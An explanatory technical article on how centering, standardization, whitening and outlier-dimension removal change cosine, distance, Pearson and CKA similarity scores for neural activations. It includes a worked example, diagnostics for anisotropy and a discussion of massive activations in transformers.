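# Centering, whitening and outlier-dimension removal before measuring neural activation similarity

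## What the corrections do to activation vectors and similarity scores

Centering, whitening and outlier-dimension removal are transformations that researchers apply to neural activations before measuring how similar they are. An activation is the number that one unit of a neural network produces for a given input. A layer with d units, or width d, turns a sentence or an image into a vector of d numbers. Brain imaging also produces vectors. For example, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) gives one value for each small volume of tissue, or voxel, while a person looks at a picture. When two inputs produce similar vectors, researchers commonly take this as a sign that the network or brain region represents the inputs similarly.

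Raw activations are often poorly suited to measuring similarity because a few outlier dimensions can dominate the score. These dimensions have very large values for every input or vary far more than the rest. Researchers respond by subtracting an average, rescaling or dropping dimensions, removing the directions with the most variance, or equalizing the variance of all directions. Each step changes some similarity scores and leaves others exactly the same. Algebra determines which scores change, but whether they improve depends on the data and the research question, so a step that helps one study can harm another.

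### Scores for pairs of inputs and for pairs of networks

Suppose an analyst runs n inputs through a network and records one layer's activations in an *activation matrix* X, with one row per input and one column for each of the layer's d dimensions. The analyst may want to compare rows of X, for example to check whether two sentences on the same topic are closer together than two sentences on different topics. The analyst may also want to measure how closely X agrees with a second matrix Y, recorded for the same n inputs from another layer or another network.

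Three scores are standard for comparing the activation vectors u and v that one network produces for two inputs. The definitions follow *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023).

- *Cosine similarity* is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when both vectors point the same way from the origin, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
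- *Euclidean distance* is ‖u − v‖, the straight-line distance between the two points.
- *Pearson correlation* is the cosine similarity that results after the analyst subtracts from u the average of u's own entries, and from v the average of v's own entries.

Any of these scores also defines *nearest neighbors*: the k inputs whose vectors are most similar to the vector of a given input.

Comparing activations across networks is harder than comparing them within one, because dimension 17 of one network has no natural counterpart in another and the two widths may differ. Neuroscientists had the same problem matching voxels in a brain with units in a computer model, and in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a method that avoids it. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the analyst first makes a table for each system, with a row and a column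 for every input. Each cell holds the dissimilarity between the activation patterns of two inputs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls this table a representational dissimilarity matrix. It is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so n inputs give n(n − 1)/2 distinct values. The analyst then correlates the values from one system with those from the other. As *Representational geometry* points out, the inputs are the same for both systems, so nobody has to match units. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation to fill in the tables and a rank correlation to compare them, but other choices are common.

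*Linear CKA* (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, rests on the same idea with dot products in place of dissimilarities. With the column means of X and Y already subtracted, the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The numerator has two equivalent readings. It is the sum of squared dot products between every dimension of X and every dimension of Y, and it is also the dot product between the two tables of similarities among inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. These scores remain in use: *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes CKA, RSA and the overlap of nearest neighbors as its main measures and computes them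 on centered activations unless it states otherwise.

### Four corrections, worked on four points

Four short texts and a layer of width two are enough to follow every correction by hand. Texts A1 and A2 are about topic A, texts B1 and B2 about topic B. A1 and B1 are formal, A2 and B2 casual. The layer's activations are

A1 = (103, 1), A2 = (97, 1), B1 = (103, −1), B2 = (97, −1).

The first coordinate records tone plus a large constant, 100, and the second records topic. The analyst cares about topic and hopes to find A1 closer to A2 than to B1.

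On the raw vectors, the cosine similarity is 1.0000 for A1 and A2, and 0.9998 both for A1 and B1 and for A1 and B2. The same-topic pair correctly scores higher, but only by about 0.0002. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). The scores here are so close because the tone coordinate contributes about 0.9999 to all three, while the topic coordinate adds 0.0001 for the same-topic pair and subtracts 0.0001 for the other two. Some real cases are more extreme. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, Timkey and van Schijndel found a dimension with a mean activation of 180, while the other dimensions averaged −0.084.

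*Centering* subtracts from every activation vector the mean vector μ over a stated set of inputs, the reference data. In matrix form, the centered activations are HX, with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Here μ = (100, 0), and the four vectors become (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The cosines are now −0.8 for A1 and A2, 0.8 for A1 and B1, and −1 for A1 and B2. Centering spread the scores out and changed A1's nearest neighbor from the other text on its topic to the other formal text. It removed the constant of 100, but the tone coordinate still has three times the spread of the topic coordinate. Tone contributes −0.9 to the cosine between A1 and A2, and topic contributes 0.1. Tone now determines the ranking, whereas before centering it added nearly the same amount to every cosine and so had little effect on the order.

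The remaining corrections change the spread of the activations, which is described by the *covariance matrix* Σ = (1/n) XcᵀXc, where Xc is the centered activation matrix. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual dimensions, and the other entries measure how much two dimensions vary together. The *principal components* are the eigenvectors of Σ. They are orthogonal directions in activation space, ordered from most to least variance, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. In the example, Σ has 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first principal component is the tone axis, with 90% of the variance, and the second is the topic axis.

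*Standardization* centers each dimension and then divides it by its standard deviation over the inputs, so dimension j of a vector x becomes (xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ. The standard deviations here are 3 and 1, so the vectors become (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The cosines are 0, 0 and −1. Tone and topic now count equally, and A1 is as close to A2 as to B1.

*Top-component removal* centers the vectors and then projects out the D principal components with the most variance. For D = 1, with p the first component as a unit vector and c a centered activation vector, the result is c − (c·p)p. In the example, this sets the tone coordinate to zero, so A1 and A2 become (0, 1) and B1 and B2 become (0, −1). The cosines are then 1, −1 and −1, which separate the vectors perfectly by topic.

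*Whitening* multiplies the centered vectors by a matrix W that turns their covariance matrix Σ into the identity (WΣWᵀ = I), so that every direction has variance 1 and no two dimensions are correlated. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) notes that infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition. A popular choice is ZCA whitening, W = Σ^(−1/2) = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, where U and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ. PCA whitening omits the leading U, and *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) explains that it differs from ZCA only by a rotation. The choice of W does not affect cosine similarity, Euclidean distance or linear CKA, because WᵀW always equals Σ⁻¹ and the dot product of two whitened vectors is therefore always (u − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ). It can affect the Pearson correlation of two vectors, because a rotation changes the average of a vector's entries. In the example, the two coordinates are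 uncorrelated, and whitening gives the same vectors as standardization.

Centering before whitening changes the result. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) lists a variant that replaces Σ with Σ + μμᵀ, the matrix of average products without the mean subtracted. Applying that variant to the four raw points gives cosines near 1.00, 0.03 and 0.00 instead of 0, 0 and −1. Some of the literature calls both procedures whitening, but from here on the word means the version with centering.

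| Treatment | Cosine A1–A2 (same topic) | Cosine A1–B1 (same tone) | Cosine A1–B2 (neither) | Distance A1–A2 | Distance A1–B1 | Distance A1–B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 6 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Centering | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Standardization or whitening | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| First component removed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Centering does not change the distances, and by distance A1 is nearest to B1. An analyst who used Euclidean distance from the start would have seen that tone dominates. Raw cosine and raw distance disagree here because the constant of 100 nearly removes tone's effect on the angles but does not change the distances.

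### Which correction changes which score

The pattern in the example holds generally. In the table below, "changes" means that the operation can change the score, and will on almost any real data. The last two rows help explain the others but are not corrections themselves.

| Operation | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Pearson correlation of two vectors | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
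| Centering | changes | same | changes | same |
| Within-vector centering | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Standardization | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Top-component removal | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Whitening | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Rotation of all vectors | same | same | changes | same |
| Multiplying all activations by one positive number | same | changes by that factor | same | same |

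Centering doesn't change Euclidean distance because the mean cancels: (u − μ) − (v − μ) = u − v. It doesn't change linear CKA either, because linear CKA already centers the data and centering again has no effect. Cosine similarity can change because it measures an angle at the origin, and centering moves the origin. Nearest neighbors and RSA have no separate row or column because the effect on them depends on the score they use. For example, centering can change RSA results based on cosine or Pearson dissimilarities, but not those based on Euclidean distances.

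Measurements on real activations fit the table. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removes the top 30 principal components of a representation and then computes two scores. The first is a debiased variant of CKA, which can fall slightly below zero, between the modified and original activations. The second is a stability score based on cosine distances within the modified activations. Without further treatment, the CKA score was −0.076 and the stability score was 0.276. Centering left the CKA score unchanged and raised the stability score to 0.417. A softened form of whitening changed the scores to −0.054 and 0.316. The increase from centering is large enough to matter when comparing papers, and some methods sections do not mention centering.

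Centering changes raw cosines more when the data lie farther from the origin. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports the average cosine between the centers of activation clusters in two models. Centering lowered it from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m, a small language model, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in DinoV2, an image model. Most of such a drop is arithmetic. Centered vectors sum to zero, so if they have similar lengths, their cosines must average slightly below zero whatever the data look like. In the four-point example, the six centered cosines average −1/3. With only two inputs, the centered vectors are exact opposites and their correlation is −1. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with simulated responses to faces and houses that had a correlation of 0.3 before the subtraction.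 An average near zero after centering is therefore not evidence about what a network has learned.

### Rotations and the choice of coordinates

Rotating all activation vectors together about the origin preserves every length and angle, so cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and linear CKA do not change. Rotation does change the effect of standardization. If the centered four points are rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates mix tone and topic, each coordinate has a variance of 5, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Standardization then divides both coordinates by the same number, which leaves the cosines at −0.8, 0.8 and −1. In the original coordinates, it changed them to 0, 0 and −1. Whitening gives 0, 0 and −1 in both cases. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) states more generally that standardization, unlike whitening, depends on the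 coordinates and leaves correlations between them in place.

Standardization suits problems confined to individual coordinates, such as one outlier dimension with very large variance. It has little effect on a dominant direction spread across many coordinates, because it rescales each coordinate separately.

Whitening goes further and removes all information about how much the activations vary in each direction. Researchers disagree about whether that information is worth keeping. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) argues that activation coordinates are arbitrary. If the next layer multiplies the activation vector h by a weight matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the network's output the same but changes the angles and distances among activations. Cain did this to two small trained image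 classifiers, and their predictions stayed the same. Cosines shifted by an average of 0.13 in the network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in the network for photographs. In both networks, the overlap between each input's old and new lists of ten nearest neighbors was 0.72. Cain concludes that roughly 28% of the neighbors changed, but this is an overestimate. The overlap measure divides the number of shared neighbors by the size of the two lists' union, so 0.72 corresponds to about eight shared neighbors out of ten. The result still supports Cain's argument. On this view, whitening is a reasonable convention because it sets the arbitrary scale of each direction by an explicit rule.

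Kornblith and colleagues considered the same substitution and drew the opposite conclusion. They accept that a rotation should not affect a similarity score, but they object to a score that is also insensitive to every other invertible linear map. Such a score gives the same value for all activation matrices of rank n, so it is useless once the width reaches the number of inputs (whitening with few inputs runs into a related problem). They also object that it discards scale, which is informative. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, and distances that depend on those components have proved useful in image tasks such as style transfer. Cain's altered networks are possible, but gradient descent does not produce them at random, because training is sensitive to the scale of each direction. For comparisons between trained networks,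 Kornblith and colleagues have the stronger case for keeping scale as a default. Their case is weaker for similarity between inputs within one network, because a direction can have a large variance for reasons that have little to do with the question, as tone did in the example.

### Centering is not within-vector centering

"Subtracting the mean" can refer to two different operations. Centering subtracts the mean of each column of the activation matrix, which is a dimension's average over the inputs. *Within-vector centering* subtracts the mean of each row, which is the average of a vector's own entries. Pearson correlation already includes within-vector centering, so applying it beforehand doesn't change the result, but centering can change it considerably.

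Brain imaging researchers have long confused two kinds of mean subtraction. In a 2018 blog post, *mean pattern subtraction confusion*, Jo Etzel says she was puzzled by papers that warned against subtracting the mean before computing correlations, since adding a constant to a vector doesn't change its correlations. The papers meant centering, which subtracts the average pattern across trials, but she was thinking of within-vector centering, which subtracts each trial's own mean. Her example has five trials with four voxels each. Trial 1 is (20, 40, 25, 30), trial 2 is trial 1 plus 15 in every voxel, and trial 5 is (30, 20, 26, 20). When she normalized each trial by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, all correlations between trials stayed the same but Euclidean distances changed. Trials 1 and 2, which had been 30 apart, became identical. When she instead subtracted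 the average pattern over the five trials, all distances stayed the same but correlations changed, with the correlation between trials 1 and 5 going from −0.88 to −0.99.

Pearson correlation stays the same when the same number is added to every dimension or the dimensions are reordered, but it can change when an arbitrary mean vector is subtracted, as Etzel's trials demonstrate. Garrido and colleagues add that the subtraction can even change which pairs of conditions have the highest correlation. The overview by Klabunde and colleagues can therefore mislead when it lists Pearson correlation as invariant to translations and rotations. Using Pearson correlation does not make centering unnecessary, because it removes a different mean, the average of each vector's own entries. The four-point example cannot illustrate this, since with two coordinates a Pearson correlation is always 1 or −1.

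### The same removal when the other coordinate is the signal

The example so far has treated topic as the signal and tone as the nuisance, but that choice depends on the research question. A researcher studying how the layer represents tone would want A1 close to B1 in the same four vectors. Centering works for that researcher because it gives a cosine of 0.8 for the two formal texts and −0.8 for the formal and casual texts on the same topic. Removing the first component then erases the signal, because A1 and A2 become the same vector and no later step can tell the formal text from the casual one. Centering, standardization and whitening only shift or reweight the data, so an analyst who has kept the mean and covariance can normally undo them, but top-component removal deletes the data along that component.

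The same trade-off appears when linear CKA compares two systems. Let Y be a one-column matrix that records only topic, with entries 1, 1, −1, −1. Its CKA with the four points is 0.11 before and after centering, 0.71 after standardization or whitening, and 1 after removal of the first component. If Y instead records tone, with entries 1, −1, 1, −1, the corresponding values are 0.99, 0.71 and 0. The increase from 0.11 to 1 after removal therefore reflects the choice of target as much as the network, and reporting only that increase would hide this.

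Even the plain mean can carry the signal, so centering can remove it. *Dimensional Coactivation for Representational Consistency in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a score for whether regions of a face, such as the eyes and the mouth, activate the same dimensions of an image model, and tests it on CelebDF-v2, a collection of real and manipulated videos. Centering lowered the score's area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, from 0.9106 to 0.459. The subtracted mean was taken over the image patches of a single sample, and the score relied on a region's average activation across its patches.

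## How to tell whether the data need correcting

Two faults can make cosine similarity uninformative. A constant offset, like the 100 in the four-point example, pushes all cosines toward 1. A few high-variance dimensions, like tone in that example, can determine which pairs look similar. The diagnostics below need no labels. An analyst can run them in the order listed, on the same layer and the same kind of inputs as the planned comparison.

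### The mean cosine of random pairs

The usual starting point is to draw pairs of inputs at random and average their cosine similarities. Kawin Ethayarajh used this average in 2019 to measure anisotropy, the uneven spread of activations over directions, in the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. As Timkey and van Schijndel write it, the estimate from N random pairs is

Â = (1/N) Σ cos(x, y).

They computed it from 500,000 pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. The last layer of GPT-2 gave 0.885. Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that assign each word one fixed vector, gave 0.130 and 0.104.

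The mean cosine between vectors depends only on their offset from the origin. For vectors of length 1 drawn independently, the expected cosine is E[x]·E[y] = ‖E[x]‖², the squared length of the mean vector. A mean cosine of 0.81 therefore means that the mean vector has length 0.9. A dimension with very large variance can leave the mean cosine at 0 if its values are positive as often as negative.

The length of the raw mean vector does not by itself show whether the data need correcting, because it depends on the scale of the activations. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) measured the input embeddings (the token vectors before the first layer) of six language models. The mean vector had length 21.99 in GPT-OSS-120B, 2.18 in SmolLM2-135M, and at most 0.35 in the other four. Shravan concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than any of those four. But the mean cosine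 is lower in GPT-OSS-120B (0.05) than in SmolLM2-135M (0.45). If the GPT-OSS-120B vectors have similar lengths, these figures imply a typical length near 98, so the offset is small in proportion. Shravan's table labels the cosines as uncentered, although the discussion once describes the GPT-OSS-120B value as what remains after centering. Input embeddings are also a poor guide to later layers, where the largest offsets usually appear.

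### Which dimensions raise the mean, and which set the ranking

If the mean cosine is high, the next step is to find which dimensions contribute most to it. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each dimension's term in the cosine over the random pairs and divided by Â, which gives shares that sum to 1. If all dimensions in a layer of width 768 contributed equally, each share would be about 0.13%. In XLNet, one dimension contributed 99.0% of the mean cosine in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension contributed 88%, and in layer 11 of GPT-2, three dimensions contributed about 27% each. These models date from 2018 and 2019.

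A dimension can contribute a large share of the average cosine without doing harm, because a nearly constant value barely affects the order of the pairs. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test. They computed the cosines of the sampled pairs, recomputed them without the k dimensions that contributed most, and squared the correlation between the two sets of scores. The closer this r² is to 0, the more the dropped dimensions had determined which pairs looked similar.

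When Timkey and van Schijndel dropped one dimension, the r² between the original and recomputed cosine similarities was 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 in the last layer of XLNet, against 0.998 for Word2Vec. In those two layers, cosine similarity over 768 dimensions in effect measured only one. The test should also cover removing more than one dimension. In layer 11 of GPT-2, r² was 0.967 without one dimension but 0.352 without three, probably because two of the layer's three large dimensions remained after the first removal. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, and found that standardization corrected much of the problem.

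Ranking dimensions by their contribution to Â can miss a high-variance dimension with a mean of zero, because it contributes almost nothing to Â. Repeating the test with the highest-variance dimensions dropped detects such dimensions.

The four-point example shows how the diagnostics respond to each fault. The r² row compares the six cosines with and without the tone coordinate.

| Diagnostic | As recorded | After centering |
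|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of the six pairs | 0.9999 | −0.33 |
| r² after dropping tone | 0.995 | 0.17 |
| Share of variance in the largest dimension | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 1.22 |

In the recorded data, tone accounts for nearly all of the mean cosine, yet r² is 0.995. After centering, r² drops to 0.17 and the correlation is negative (−0.41), so pairs that look alike with tone included tend to look different without it. An analyst should therefore repeat the r² test after centering, because the test can then expose a high-variance dimension that the offset had hidden.

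### Variance shares, the component spectrum and the participation ratio

The last two rows of the table stay the same because variance is measured around the mean. They detect high-variance dimensions and ignore offsets.

The simplest of these measures is the share of total variance in the highest-variance dimension. A useful comparison is the first principal component's share, which can never be smaller. In the example, both shares are 0.90. After a 45-degree rotation, the largest share for any dimension is 0.50, while the first component's is still 0.90. A wide gap like this means the dominant direction runs across many coordinates, so rescaling or dropping single coordinates will have little effect.

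The component spectrum extends the comparison to all components. It lists the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix in descending order, and a steep drop after the first few indicates that a handful of directions control the distances. The participation ratio condenses the spectrum into one number,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio equals 1 when all variance lies along one direction and d when all d directions have equal variance. In the example, where the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, it is (9 + 1)² / (81 + 1) = 1.22. Some papers divide the ratio by the number of eigenvalues, so in a layer of width 768, reported values of 0.003 and 2.3 can describe the same data.

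The participation ratio also depends on the number of inputs. For n inputs and d independent Gaussian dimensions with equal variance, it is about nd/(n + d), so 100 inputs at width 768 give about 88 although the true value is 768. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) profiled eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Using 100 prompts ranked the models almost the same as using 1,000 (rank correlation at least 0.98), but the ranking from 10 prompts was unrelated to the ranking from 1,000 (0.05). Changing the text collection shifted the values by up to a factor of three. Comparisons between models therefore need the same inputs and the same sample size.

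Outlier dimensions in those eight models were moderate compared with those in BERT and XLNet. In the last layer, the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the variance on average (range 1% to 17%), and the five largest accounted for about 19%. When Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the five largest at three standard deviations, the ranking of the models by participation ratio did not change. In the middle layers of all eight models, however, nearly all the variance lay along a single direction.

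### Massive activations

The likely reason for that collapse is a small number of tokens with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions. Sun and colleagues (2024) counted an activation as massive if its absolute value was above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that these thresholds do not suit smaller models, which show the same pattern at lower values. Massive activations usually occur at the first token of the input, and sometimes at periods, line breaks and other delimiters. Their values hardly depend on the text. They typically arise in early layers, persist through the middle of the network and shrink near the output, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali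 and colleagues, 2026).

Current explanations start from the attention mechanism, through which each token collects information from earlier ones. The attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, the weight tends to go to the first token, which every later token can see. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the link between attention sinks and massive activations in Llama and Qwen models. Each layer normalizes its input, which turns a token with massive activations into a sparse, nearly constant vector that can act as a sink. The massive activations come from particular feed-forward networks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single input channel triggers them once its value passes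 a threshold, and argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

Sinks alone do not explain why training makes the values so large, since normalization cancels most of the size before the next layer uses it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes an explanation based on gradients, the signals that adjust the weights during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Passing back through normalization shrinks the gradient in proportion to 1/rms(x), where rms(x) is the root-mean-square size of the token's vector, so a very large vector reduces the accumulated gradient that passes back. A modified network that weakened these gradients by other means had much smaller massive activations but kept its attention sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a learned gate on the attention output reduced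 massive activations in Pythia-410M and in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, which is compatible with this explanation.

McClendon and colleagues attribute the limit on this growth to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. In their runs, the peak value scaled roughly with one over the square root of the decay coefficient. They also compared three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds and found no overlap among the top three dimensions, so a list of outlier dimensions from one model can't be relied on for a retrained copy.

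Attention sinks cannot be the whole cause of massive activations, because Fahradyan and colleagues found such activations in image classifiers that have no attention. They propose that large values make a network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. These activations also affect performance. In a small GPT model, setting the four dominant activations to zero lowered accuracy from 63% to 26%, while zeroing four random ones made no appreciable difference.

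The effect on similarity measurements depends on which tokens the activation matrix includes. First tokens lie far from all others, so if the matrix includes every token, the direction between the two groups can account for nearly all the variance. A participation ratio near 1 then reflects this separation and is no evidence about how ordinary tokens differ from one another.

Mean pooling, which averages the token vectors of a sentence into one vector, creates a different problem. Suppose the first token has a value of 2,000 in one dimension and all other tokens are near 0. The average is about 100 for a sentence of 20 tokens and 200 for a sentence of 10. After pooling, the dimension has both faults, a large offset and a high variance, and the variance comes from differences in sentence length.

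The diagnostics are therefore worth computing both with and without the first tokens. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) leaves out the first 16 positions of each document for this reason.

### Testing whether the variance share predicts errors

The diagnostics describe the shape of the data but don't show whether that shape makes similarity scores worse. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested this on 19 encoders (models that turn a text into a vector) with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Ten were trained to give related texts a high cosine, and nine were general language models such as GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Parupudi applied 19 similarity metrics to sentence pairs from seven datasets on semantic similarity, paraphrase and inference, and measured the rank correlation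 between each metric and the human labels.

The result depended on the share of variance in the largest dimension. For the ten encoders with a share below 1%, the best alternative metric beat cosine by only 0.001 on average. For the other nine, the margin was 0.055, where cosine averaged 0.324. Comparing the rank order of the two vectors' entries gained 0.053 by itself, so the margin does not come from picking the best of many metrics afterward. Manhattan (L1) distance, the sum of absolute differences, gained 0.028, and three related metrics gained between 0.034 and 0.051. All of these metrics limit the influence of a single huge coordinate. Ranking ignores how large the coordinate is beyond its position in the order, and summing absolute differences gives it less weight than summing squares. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each vector's own mean, stayed within 0.0002 of cosine everywhere.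 This is plausible because one large entry among hundreds barely changes that mean.

Across the 19 encoders, the variance share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain over cosine. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one dimension. The mean cosine of random pairs predicted the gain less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69. Training method, model size and vector length did not explain the pattern. E5-Mistral, which was trained for cosine, had a variance share of 2.6% and benefited from the alternatives, whereas multilingual BERT, a general language model, had a share of 0.5% and did not benefit.

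| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance share of largest dimension | Participation ratio, as a fraction of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.411 | 0.003 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.002 | 0.119 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.150 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.371 |

To test whether the dominant directions cause the errors, Parupudi projected out the top principal components and rescored every pair. In the nine encoders with a high variance share, removing one component raised cosine's average from 0.324 to 0.364 and cut the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 38%. Removing five cut the advantage by 76%, and removing ten cut it by 87% and raised cosine's average to 0.417. Removing ten random directions as a control cut the advantage by only 10%. In the ten other encoders,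 removing the top ten components lowered cosine's average by 0.014, evidently because those components carried useful information.

Parupudi does not call this a clean causal proof, because removing a component also removes anything else it encodes. The random control addresses the objection that deleting any ten directions would have helped, but it does not resolve this problem. The study also has no condition with centering alone, so it is unclear how much of cosine's recovery comes from removing an offset. The datasets consist of short, mostly English texts. Even so, the variance share is the best-supported warning sign available for text encoders. The 1% threshold is less well supported, since Parupudi used it to divide these encoders and did not test it on new ones.

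### What a high mean cosine does not prove

Cosine scores can be informative even when their mean is high. In E5-large, random pairs have a mean cosine of 0.696, higher than in Qwen2.5-7B, yet no single dimension dominates and the alternative metrics bring no usable gain. Wagh and Singh (2026) report a more extreme case in *Lost in State Space*. Mean-pooled vectors from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, had a mean cosine of 0.984. Although the scores fell within a narrow range, their rank correlation with human similarity ratings still reached 0.65.

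A high mean cosine also doesn't show that the vectors lack information. Wagh and Singh studied Mamba-130M, a small language model that processes text by updating an internal state instead of using attention. The final states of different sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999. A classifier trained on these states to recognize grammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Wagh and Singh attribute this to nearly constant input, but their other results count against that explanation. Final states supported 79% accuracy on a sentiment task, and their cosines had a rank correlation of 0.28 with human similarity ratings. The differences between sentences therefore carried information, though they were tiny compared with the offset. The mean cosine also depends on the choice of inputs. For mean-pooled vectors from the same model, it was 0.997 on one set of sentences and 0.453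 on ten sentences chosen to be unrelated.

Finally, a large offset can have a function in the network. Tuomi removed the component along the mean direction from the activations of Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. At layer 10, about nine times as many feed-forward units became strongly active, and the model's predictions changed far more than after an equally large change in a random direction. The offset apparently keeps most of these units off by default. An analyst may still subtract it when comparing inputs, since a value that all inputs share cannot distinguish them. But a high mean cosine does not by itself show that the offset is an artifact.

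## Subtracting the mean

To see why centering helps cosine similarity, write two activation vectors as the mean μ plus a remainder, u = μ + a and v = μ + b. Their dot product is

u·v = ‖μ‖² + μ·a + μ·b + a·b.

Only the last term, a·b, compares how the two inputs differ from the average. The first term is the same for every pair, and each of the middle terms depends on one input alone. When μ is long, these three terms outweigh a·b, and the raw cosine carries little information about the pair. Centering removes μ, so the cosine then measures the angle between a and b. The information lost with μ depends on which inputs the analyst averaged.

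### What the mean contains in a transformer

Part of the mean is a constant that the network builds up layer by layer. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the mean vector's length stayed between 33% and 44% of the average activation length from layer 2 to layer 28, while the activations grew fivefold. If the vectors have similar lengths, their mean cosine is about the square of this ratio, or 0.11 to 0.19. The constant accumulates because the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add small vectors that point in roughly the same direction. The average input embedding contributes almost nothing to it.

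Including massive activations in the mean can also make unrelated tokens look similar after centering. Suppose the first token of a text has a value of 2,000 in one dimension, the other 99 tokens have 0 there, and the analyst averages over all 100. The mean is 20 in that dimension, so centering gives every ordinary token a value of −20. If the rest of each token's vector has length 10, two ordinary tokens that are otherwise orthogonal now have a cosine of 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. The analyst can avoid this by leaving out the first tokens, as Tuomi does, or by computing a separate mean for each position.

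Token frequency also affects the mean, especially in embeddings. Shravan reports that Mu and Viswanath observed in 2018 that word embeddings share a dominant mean direction and a few top components, which reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) recounts an explanation by Biś and colleagues (2021), who attribute the offset to training. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by the dot product of that token's output embedding with the current activation vector. Each training step moves the embedding of the correct next token toward the activation vector and all other embeddings away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes its embedding in the same direction. Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the average removed nearly all of the anisotropy.

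Rare tokens probably don't fully explain anisotropy in hidden layers. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports anisotropy in models that read single bytes or characters, whose small vocabularies contain few rare tokens. The 2024 version attributes it to self-attention itself. Token frequency still matters when centering embeddings, because a mean over the vocabulary counts a rare token as heavily as "the", whereas a mean over running text weights each token by how often it occurs. The two means can differ considerably.

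### Which inputs to average over

The analyst can compute the mean over a general corpus, over the inputs under study, or separately for each token position or group of inputs, and each choice removes something different from the activations.

| Mean taken over | What centering erases | Where this causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| A general corpus | What all ordinary text has in common | The inputs differ in kind from the corpus |
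| The inputs under study | Whatever these inputs share, including a common topic | There are few inputs, or one type dominates |
| Each token position | Average differences between positions | The same position always holds the same kind of content |
| Each language or other group | All differences between the group averages | The study is about those differences |

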